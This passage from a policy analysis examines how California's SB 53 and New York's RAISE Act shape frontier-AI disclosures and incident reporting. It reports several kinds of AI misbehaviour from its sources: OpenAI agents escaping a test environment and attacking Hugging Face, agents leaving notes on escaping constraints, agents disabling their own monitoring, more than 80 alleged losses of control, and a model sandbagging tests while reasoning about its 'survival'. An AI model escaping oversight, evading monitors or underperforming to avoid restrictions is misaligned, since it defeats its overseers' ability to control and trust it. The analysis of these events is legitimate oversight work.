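| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 12 of 13 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 10 of 12 | 83% |

The scores rise overall, but unevenly. Each scenario is worth about eight percentage points, and some results look like luck. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 passed a scenario about evading a firewall, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed it. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored lower than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 models "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability".

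The series has little room left to rise, so it couldn't show how much better Astra is. OpenAI's other tests have similar problems. OpenAI chose its 63 new capture-the-flag exercises partly because GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved them, which makes later models look better by comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol already scores 96.7% on them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws.

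### How forecasters have used developers' reports

Forecasters were already using OpenAI's risk levels in their questions before SB 53 took effect. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, with 421 respondents. Dean and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which researches and forecasts the course of AI. The project graded the answers with AI Digest and the research organisation Epoch AI in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026.

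Four of the questions asked whether OpenAI would report a higher risk level by the end of 2025, using the levels in its 2023 framework:

| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Annulled |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |

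Such forecasts can be scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where lower is better. The median forecasts score 0.26 on the three questions with known answers, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge skill, but they give no sign that the median forecaster could predict these declarations.

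Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on weapons. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to respondents underestimating how much models could help people without expertise, and to a lesser extent to some expecting OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risk. OpenAI did raise the level, and its later "cannot rule out" labels suggest that forecasters should also allow for companies declaring early that a threshold has been reached.

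The persuasion question had no answer because OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. OpenAI also dropped the Medium level in that revision, and two of the other questions depended on it. If no model had reached Medium by then, forecasters might have had to annul those questions too.

Respondents did better on the survey's questions about test scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, respondents expected 62% and the result was 82%. Some had again expected companies to withhold high scores. Test scores have the advantage of a fixed scale, which the risk levels lack.

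The forecasting site Metaculus also hosted versions of the survey questions, and its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* lists 13 questions. Few people answered the ones about OpenAI's ratings. *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025* drew six forecasters and resolved as yes. The weapons question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), had a community forecast of 40% from nine people, somewhat closer to the result than the survey's 30%.

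Epoch AI also maintains a public database of AI models. Epoch can take names and release dates from developers' reports, but it still has to get training compute from other disclosures or estimate it.

The 2025 questions were all about the situation on 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect, so they tested forecasts against voluntary reports rather than California filings. Anyone writing similar questions about the filings should name the framework version, state whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching a level, and decide in advance how the question resolves if the company removes that level from its framework.

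## What do only the regulators see?

Release dates, system cards and threshold announcements all concern models that a company has released or chosen to talk about. State offices also receive confidential submissions about internal use and serious incidents, but their dataset probably isn't much better than the public's. The confidential submissions can be short descriptions too, and the definition of a reportable incident may exclude the best-known AI incident of 2026.

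### Summaries of internal use

AGORA's copy of SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months by default, but a developer can specify another "reasonable schedule" in writing. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, a developer can only request another schedule and needs DIGIT's agreement to use it. A company that wanted to report once a year would only have to inform California, which would then have to argue that a year was unreasonable.

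Neither law specifies how much detail to give, as with the summaries in transparency reports. The developer doesn't have to name the model, state when staff began using it, give test scores or estimate how much research the model does. A company that made no assessment in a given quarter arguably has nothing to send. But it couldn't skip assessments forever, because it must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses internal use.

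It is also unclear whether testing counts as internal use. Using a model to write code for the company's engineers clearly counts, but having it attack practice targets in a closed test environment is harder to classify. The question matters because California's allegations about OpenAI mostly concern agents that escaped during testing.

The summaries may not reach the regulators early, either. DIGIT's current guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each quarter to submit them. If staff began using a new model on 1 January 2027, the summary covering it would be due by 30 April, 119 days later, or 30 days later if they began on 31 March. A company that released the model before the summary was due would already have had to publish a transparency report, which anyone could read. The summaries therefore add the most information when a company uses a model internally for many months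 or never releases it.

Both states require their offices to review the incident reports that developers send. Neither law clearly requires anyone to review the internal-use summaries.

### Incident reports and employee reports

The two states' rules differ more for confidential submissions than for public documents:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or as the developer specifies | Quarterly, or as DIGIT agrees |
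| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief, that one occurred |
| If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Employee reports | To the attorney general, among others | No channel in the RAISE Act |
| What the office may expressly pass to other agencies | Incident and employee reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |

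The two states' deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. Suppose an engineer finds strong evidence in logs on 1 March that an agent hid its activity from the company's monitoring, and the company confirms this on 22 March. New York's 72 hours would arguably start on 1 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, and report on 6 April. Filing dates would then be a poor guide to when incidents happened, but both states' forms also ask for the date of the incident.

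The forms must also ask for the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use. Neither law requires a field for the model's name, its capabilities or the number of similar events that didn't meet the definition. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to. The offices can choose whether to review reports from the public.

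California's SB 53 protects employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. These internal reports don't automatically go to the state.

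An employee's report could be the most informative of the three types of submission, because the company doesn't write it and the employee doesn't have to wait for an incident. But these reports will be irregular, and their number will depend on how safe employees feel reporting as well as on how dangerous the models are. For example, reports might double the year after the first whistleblower keeps her job, even if the models are no more dangerous.

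### Who can read them

Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, and California also exempts employee reports. Journalists and researchers therefore can't get these documents through an ordinary records request. Neither state's exemption expires, so a summary about a model could stay confidential years after the company has released, replaced and withdrawn that model.

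New York's exemption for internal-use summaries may contain a drafting mistake. It refers to assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the section that contains the matching duty, so New York's drafters may have moved the duty without adjusting the reference. A court would probably still treat the summaries as exempt, since section 1421 requires developers to describe these assessments in their frameworks and DIGIT must let developers submit the summaries confidentially.

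Only staff with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries at California's Office of Emergency Services. The office and the attorney general may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or suitable state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision that allows this doesn't mention internal-use summaries, so they might stay with a handful of the office's staff.

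New York allows wider sharing of the same kind of information. DIGIT may send incident reports and summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The documents remain exempt from New York's public records law after DIGIT shares them. If any official compares several companies' internal use, it will more likely be someone in New York.

### What reaches the public later

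Starting from 1 January 2027, California will send its legislature and governor anonymized annual reports on incidents and on employees' disclosures. SB 53 doesn't provide for a similar report on internal-use summaries, so the public may not even learn how many the Office of Emergency Services received.

New York's first annual report is due a year later, from 1 January 2028. It must contain:

- anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents DIGIT has reviewed;
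- any information that DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models;
- any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends;
- any developments relevant to the law's purposes.

The second item is broad enough for DIGIT to report, for example, that four of seven developers were internally using a model more capable than any they had released, but nothing requires it to. Both states' reports must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

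Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult because there are so few of them. If California reported one incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of agents attacked another company, every reader would know which company it meant. The office may therefore publish little beyond a count.

Small counts also make weak trend data. If incidents occur independently, a year with none is consistent with an underlying rate of up to about three a year, because at that rate one year in twenty would have none. Suppose California counted one incident in 2026 and three in 2027. Even if the underlying rate stayed the same, at least three of the four incidents would fall in the second year 31% of the time.

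### What a release-based record misses

A developer can publish a model's work without publishing a transparency report, because sharing the work doesn't make the model available to anyone and so doesn't count as deployment. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, cautioning that results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors.

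About a week earlier, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits. A forecaster who tracked only releases would have seen no new OpenAI flagship that month and might have inferred that progress was slowing, although the company had built a successor and judged it unsafe to sell.

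Outsiders see models late even when companies do release them. A forecaster can estimate how much progress this delay hides by multiplying the time between internal use and release by the usual rate of progress. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best models had recently been gaining about 15 points a year on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For scale, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, scores 167.

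| Gap | Basis | Points hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 27 days | From OpenAI's 7 August statement about Astra's hacking ability to its release on 3 September | 1.1 |
| 44 days | From OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of an unreleased model to Astra's release, if they were the same model | 1.8 |
| Four months | Assumed | 5 |

The first two gaps are minimums, since OpenAI had the models before it mentioned them. Companies rarely publish when internal use began, so the four-month figure is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that unreleased models improve at the same rate as released ones, which Epoch AI can test.

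A constant gap would shift the whole trend by a few points without changing its slope, so a forecaster who wanted only the rate of progress could ignore it. A changing gap would distort the rate as well. If the best internal model improves by *r* points a year and the gap lengthens by *d* years each year, the best released model improves by only *r*(1 − *d*) points a year. For example, if the gap grew from one month to five over a year, *d* would be a third. If the best internal model improved by 15 points that year, outsiders would measure only 10.

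This is a realistic concern now, because OpenAI delayed Astra to strengthen its safeguards and then shelved Astra's successor. Regulators might learn from the internal-use summaries that stronger models exist, but the law doesn't require the dates or scores needed to correct the trend.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment that it meant to keep offline. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, the test used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI called "even more capable". OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. An agent escaped through a software vulnerability and reached the internet. In a joint letter on 4 August, 15 states criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that the environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney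 General's Office, 2026).

According to OpenAI's account in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the agents then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. California's complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

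This looks like exactly what an incident-reporting law is for. But an event must fit one of four definitions to count as a critical safety incident under SB 53:

| Critical safety incident | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The right kind of event, but no known harm on the required scale |
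| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The definition based on catastrophic risk comes close to covering the July attack, which was arguably both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But on the natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm reaches the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The wording leaves a little room to argue that any harm is enough if it comes from an event that might have been catastrophic, and on that reading the attack would probably qualify.

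The remaining question is whether the agents deceived anyone. They got around OpenAI's controls by exploiting a software flaw, which isn't necessarily deceptive. The 15 attorneys general, citing Reuters, wrote that the agent had left notes for future versions of itself, some about how to escape OpenAI's constraints. If the agents were trying to hide these notes, the notes would be better evidence of deception than the break-out is.

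The definition also excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, not to see whether models would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. OpenAI itself has supplied some of the evidence of increased risk. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company calls the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

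The attack was therefore reportable only if OpenAI's records show deception, or if the state takes a broad view of catastrophic risk. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because it would be confidential. New York uses the same definition, so the RAISE Act wouldn't settle whether the attack would be reportable if it happened again next year.

The definition also produces odd results. A developer would have to report an escaped agent that injured one patient by disrupting a hospital, but might not have to report one that caused $900 million of damage to businesses and hurt nobody.

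A less well-known discovery may fit the law's reporting criteria better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to passages of California's complaint described by the Associated Press. This happened outside the July test and involved OpenAI's own monitoring. Whether it was reportable would still depend on whether the agents used deception and how much the risk had increased.

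### More than 80 losses of control

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the lawsuit made public a number that neither transparency law would have revealed. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents "over 80 times during testing". The state told NPR that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

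The state seems to have learned this through its investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI about seven weeks before the suit. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. SB 53's incident reports go to a different office. Even if OpenAI had reported every one of these events to that office, the public would have received only anonymized totals, starting next year.

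The figure of 80 incidents is an allegation about what OpenAI told the state. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, which could suggest that the others were similar. The complaint does describe some serious ones. It alleges that agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and that swarms of agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

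OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. The state, however, alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

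A forecaster can't turn this figure into a rate, because the complaint gives it without a period, a count of tests or a definition of losing control. OpenAI lost control of agents nearly twice a week if all 80 events took place between 1 January and the day of the lawsuit, but about once every two weeks if they were spread over three years. Without a definition, an agent that briefly contacted a website outside its test might count the same as 700 agents attacking a company for days.

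A later figure wouldn't necessarily show a trend either. OpenAI reviewed its models' activity after the July attack and found more incidents, so the number of known incidents would have grown even if agents had been behaving better. Likewise, a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more losses of control than one that hardly looks.

Few of the 80 events may meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident, and possibly none do. California's first annual report could therefore truthfully show zero incidents for a year in which one company told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control. The official count would then be a very misleading measure of how often AI systems escape control.

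The caption of California's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. In August, MLex (2026) reported that state attorneys general were turning to consumer protection statutes over the hack because they lacked a law written for it, and that some observers doubted whether such statutes suit internal testing of products that nobody can buy. California did have a frontier AI law in SB 53, but it deals mainly with disclosure, and the state wants a court to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models. That goal may explain the choice of laws better than SB 53's narrow definition of an incident does, though the definition may also have contributed.

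### The case for secrecy

In SB 53, California's legislature justifies keeping incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports confidential on the grounds that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is convincing for some of the material. A useful report on how agents disabled a company's monitoring would explain the weakness they exploited, and other companies might have the same weakness. Publishing the report before those companies had fixed their systems would help attackers.

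Companies also have a commercial interest in keeping internal-use summaries secret. A summary could reveal to competitors that a developer has a much stronger model, how the developer uses it in research, and roughly when a product might follow. If the summaries were public, developers would probably remove these details, which a forecaster would want most.

The third reason is candour, since the usefulness of an internal-use summary depends on how much the company volunteers. A safety team can write more frankly for a few officials than for journalists, investors and opposing lawyers. The lawsuit may make frankness harder. OpenAI gave the attorney general's office a number that soon appeared in a complaint against the company. The number seems to have come from an investigation rather than a confidential filing, but that may not reassure other developers much.

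Employees have a stronger claim to secrecy than companies do, because only a few people at each developer may know about a particular danger, so even an anonymous report could reveal who wrote it.

These arguments apply much more to full submissions than to totals, and more to recent information than to old information. Publishing how many developers used a stronger unreleased model in the previous year would not help attackers and would tell competitors very little. There is also less reason to keep a summary secret once the company has released the model and fixed the problems the summary describes.

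## How reliable are the published statements?

Companies write their own frameworks and system cards, run most of the tests themselves, and decide which results to include. Forecasters have to trust them about many things that outsiders can't check. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give some reason for that trust, because a large developer that lies about catastrophic risk or breaks the promises in its framework can face a civil penalty. The laws give much less protection against a report that is true but omits the most important results.

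### False statements and broken promises

According to AGORA's copy, SB 53 bans two kinds of false statement. Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans cover statements outside the required documents, so a false claim in a blog post or interview could also break the law. A false claim about a model's mathematics score probably wouldn't, unless the score was relevant to catastrophic risk.

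The bans don't apply to statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company reported that its model solved 20% of a set of hacking exercises, then discovered that a software fault had hidden many successes and the true figure was 60%. The company would probably be protected if it had checked its software in the usual way, but perhaps not if an engineer had warned about the fault before publication. This exception lets companies publish early and correct mistakes later, but a published score can be badly wrong without breaking the law.

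The exception covers only statements. A large developer that skips a test it promised in its framework has broken the law even if it honestly thought the test was unnecessary, though the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that lied about catastrophic risk would break SB 53 without facing it. New York's penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, also apply to false or misleading statements on these subjects, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Ten violations could therefore cost a company up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so it's unclear whether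 a false claim repeated in five documents is one violation or five.

These are small sums for the companies involved. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set penalties ten times as high, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). Bad publicity and the burden of an investigation are probably stronger deterrents.

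### What a true report can leave out

A company that never tests whether its model can help someone make a weapon has no result to misreport, and it breaks the law only if it promised the test in its framework.

Selective reporting is harder to judge. Suppose a model does badly on six hacking tests and well on four, and the company's summary describes only the six. If the company wrote that its testing had found no serious hacking ability, the attorney general could argue that this was misleading. A case would be much harder to win if the company wrote only that the model had done badly on six named tests, because that statement would be true.

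Even a score that a company reports in full may differ from the one it uses to make decisions. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported results on a set of questions about practical problems in making biological weapons. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking refused to answer, or gave only a limited safe answer, 30% of the time, which made its score look low. GPT-5.2-Codex did so only 0.1% of the time. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating the model. If a model answered 60% of the questions correctly and refused another 30%, a chart could show 60% while OpenAI based its decision on 90%. OpenAI explained this in the card, but a company could publish only the chart and its score would still be accurate.

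A company can also publish a misleading score without knowing it. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes "sandbagged", or deliberately underperformed, on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Penalties for false statements can't correct such errors, because the company may believe the score is accurate.

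### The first public test

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the release had broken the law. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars the company from releasing a model rated High unless it has safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported when the model came out. OpenAI had safeguards against misuse. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required people who often used the riskiest functions to verify their identity. The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

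OpenAI wrote in the model's card that it monitored internal use of the model, but that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to satisfy the formal safeguards report the company would need for internal deployment risks. It didn't claim to have a full set of misalignment safeguards, and argued that the framework didn't require them for this model.

That defence depends on a note in the card, where OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed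 this.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

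The Midas Project has the better argument on the wording. OpenAI conceded that readers could take the framework to require the safeguards regardless of autonomy, and it says it meant to write the exception it relies on. The duty to follow a framework would mean little if a company could narrow a published promise by explaining later what it had meant. Still, OpenAI's reading makes sense as safety policy, since a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to escape or carry out sabotage. A court might also be lenient about the drafting because OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law.

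OpenAI's claim about autonomy is also hard to check. Its card acknowledges that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Other parts of the card give some reason for doubt:

- OpenAI wrote that the model's simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
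- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model find new results after tens of hours of analysis.
- Apollo gave the model an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to do harm.

None of this establishes that the model had the autonomy OpenAI had in mind. Apollo's tasks, for example, were short, and Apollo explicitly told the model to commit sabotage. But since OpenAI had set no threshold, it's not clear what evidence could have proved the company wrong, so the ban on false statements is of little use against such claims.

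It is also unclear which document was legally binding. OpenAI didn't publish its separate compliance document until May. If the Preparedness Framework wasn't OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February, breaking it wouldn't by itself have broken the law. In the answers Nolan reported, OpenAI argued about the meaning of its wording but didn't dispute that the framework was binding.

California's attorney general hasn't publicly settled any of this. His office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and it seems to have taken no public action under SB 53 over the release by early December. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is about later incidents, and its caption cites other laws. The lack of public action doesn't show that OpenAI complied, since the office may have investigated privately, decided the case was too weak, or never looked into it.

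The disputed wording also still seems to be in place. OpenAI promised to clarify it in future versions of the framework, but the April 2025 version appears to be the latest. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification by 7 March if the February note materially changed the framework, but required nothing more if the note only explained what the framework already meant.

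### Does liability make companies say less?

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives companies a reason to write less, because much of the case against OpenAI can be made from its own card. OpenAI wrote there that it was treating the model as High and that its monitoring of internal use was inadequate. A cautious lawyer might advise leaving out the statement about monitoring next time. ZwillGen told developers that their legal teams would have to decide which internal protocols and test results they could "safely" withhold, though it also warned against redacting so much that the documents stopped being useful.

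Liability may also affect how companies describe their results. It is legally safer for a company to say it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold than to say the model is below it, because later evidence can hardly prove "cannot rule out" false. If lawyers come to prefer that phrase, forecasters will see it more often even when models haven't changed.

But a company can also protect itself by disclosing more. A developer that publishes its test conditions, error ranges and doubts can more easily show that a mistaken statement was reasonable. An unqualified claim that a model is safe is easier to attack as misleading than one that gives the evidence and its limits.

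There is little sign so far that OpenAI or Anthropic has started disclosing less. OpenAI's February card included several unflattering results about one of its main safeguards, a model that checks conversations for dangerous hacking requests. Testers made 21 attempts to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that works across many harmful requests, and six succeeded completely. The UK AI Security Institute found another after about ten hours of manual work. Both companies have continued to publish long cards since then, but they also published detailed cards before the law, so they aren't the best test of its effect. It would be more informative to see whether less open companies began to publish more, or whether particular tests disappeared from one card to the next.

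### How open companies were before SB 53

The best baseline is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company disclosed enough information. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing), the model itself (including tests of its abilities and risks), and how people use it after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their practices and gathered the information themselves for the six that didn't submit reports, including Anthropic and xAI.

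The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an especially low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

The fall of about 17 points doesn't mean that companies became that much more secretive, because in 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and scored a different group of companies, including four for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that they made several indicators harder to meet. A change in method also affected the earlier rise from 37 to 58. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and much of the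 improvement came from information that companies published in response.

Following the same companies removes one of these problems. Wan and colleagues list six falls between 2024 and 2025:

| Company | Fall in points |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 2 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Google | 6 |
| OpenAI | 14 |
| Meta | 29 |
| Mistral | 37 |

The average fall is 15.5 points, but Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost. The average fall for the other four companies is just under seven points, and tougher criteria could explain some or all of that. Mistral was one of the companies that didn't submit a report in 2025, which may have lowered its score. Stanford HAI, a research institute, notes the change in criteria but says that individual companies became significantly less transparent.

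When a company stops disclosing a particular fact, that is firmer evidence of decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but it didn't disclose the figure for its 2025 model. The 2024 figure was less than 1% of SB 53's threshold, yet AI21 Labs was among the three highest scorers in 2025, so a high position in the index doesn't mean that a company builds the kind of model the law covers.

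The most relevant finding for forecasters is that companies usually reported many tests but often said little about their methods and gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a forecaster can't tell whether a model scored higher on a test because it is more capable or because it had already seen some of the answers. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require disclosure of this overlap, so the law alone may not improve companies' scores on that indicator.

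The researchers finished the scores before October 2025 and published the index that December, so it can't be used to measure the law's effects. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A higher score in a later edition would show that companies disclosed more, but their disclosures could still be inaccurate.

### Checks from outside

SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, which could test whether published statements are accurate. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* concludes that verified compliance is needed but SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". That is a little harsh, since large developers must also follow their frameworks and summarise the results of their assessments, but nobody has to verify those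 results before a company publishes them.

Several outside checks exist or are on the way. Some would check the data by testing a model or examining its results, while others would check only whether the company had followed its procedures.

| Check | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators named in system cards | Now | Data, from the evaluators' own tests |
| Audits under Illinois's SB 315 | From 2028 | Compliance |
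| California's auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Passed in 2026 | Depends on what auditors are hired to do |
| New York's enforcement unit | Announced in November 2026 | Compliance and false statements |
| New York's research centre at Binghamton | Launched in November 2026 | Data from its own tests, and a review of frameworks |

Apart from developers, only outside evaluators already produce data about models before release. For GPT-5.3-Codex, they included two companies, Irregular and Apollo, and the American and British government institutes. Evaluators depend on the developer for access, and readers usually depend on the developer's account of what the evaluators found. OpenAI gave Apollo's average scores, for example, but reported the American institute's findings on hacking without scores. When evaluators publish their own accounts, readers can check whether the developer left out anything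 important.

Illinois will be the first state to require audits under these frontier laws. The Paypers (2026) describes them as "independent safety compliance audits", which suggests that auditors will mainly check whether a company did what it promised. Their value to forecasters will depend on how specific the promises are. An auditor checking a promise to give every model the same test might find errors in the scores, but a company with a vague framework could pass without anyone rerunning a test or checking a number.

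California's two auditor laws may make it easier to find a credible auditor. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire one, so the laws' effect on the filings will probably depend on whether developers choose to, what they ask the auditor to examine, and whether they publish the result.

New York's enforcement unit has the clearest role in pursuing false statements. Attorney General Letitia James has chosen Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it, and EconoTimes reported in mid-November that hiring was under way. The unit will also handle other AI safety laws, assist other investigators and develop policy proposals. An investigation could reveal important data, as California's inquiry into OpenAI did, but it would normally begin only after someone suspected a violation, so it would be a poor way to find ordinary errors in test results.

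The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University could become a better check on the data. It has $55 million in donations and capital, and The Paypers reports that it will independently evaluate advanced AI systems as well as review companies' frameworks. If it ran the same tests on every major model after release, it could produce a comparable series that didn't depend on developers' own reports. It might not be able to confirm the results in a system card, however, because outsiders normally have to test the finished product with its safeguards on. A lower score at Binghamton could mean that the safeguards were working, the centre had used weaker tools, or the company had overstated what its model could do.

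To tell these explanations apart, the centre would need the company's test questions, software settings and records of individual attempts. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers redacted information, but not test records that companies never included in a published document. The people most likely to notice a false score are the employees who ran the test, and SB 53's whistleblower protections may cover them. If an employee shows that reporting the score contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

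## What would turn the filings into usable data?

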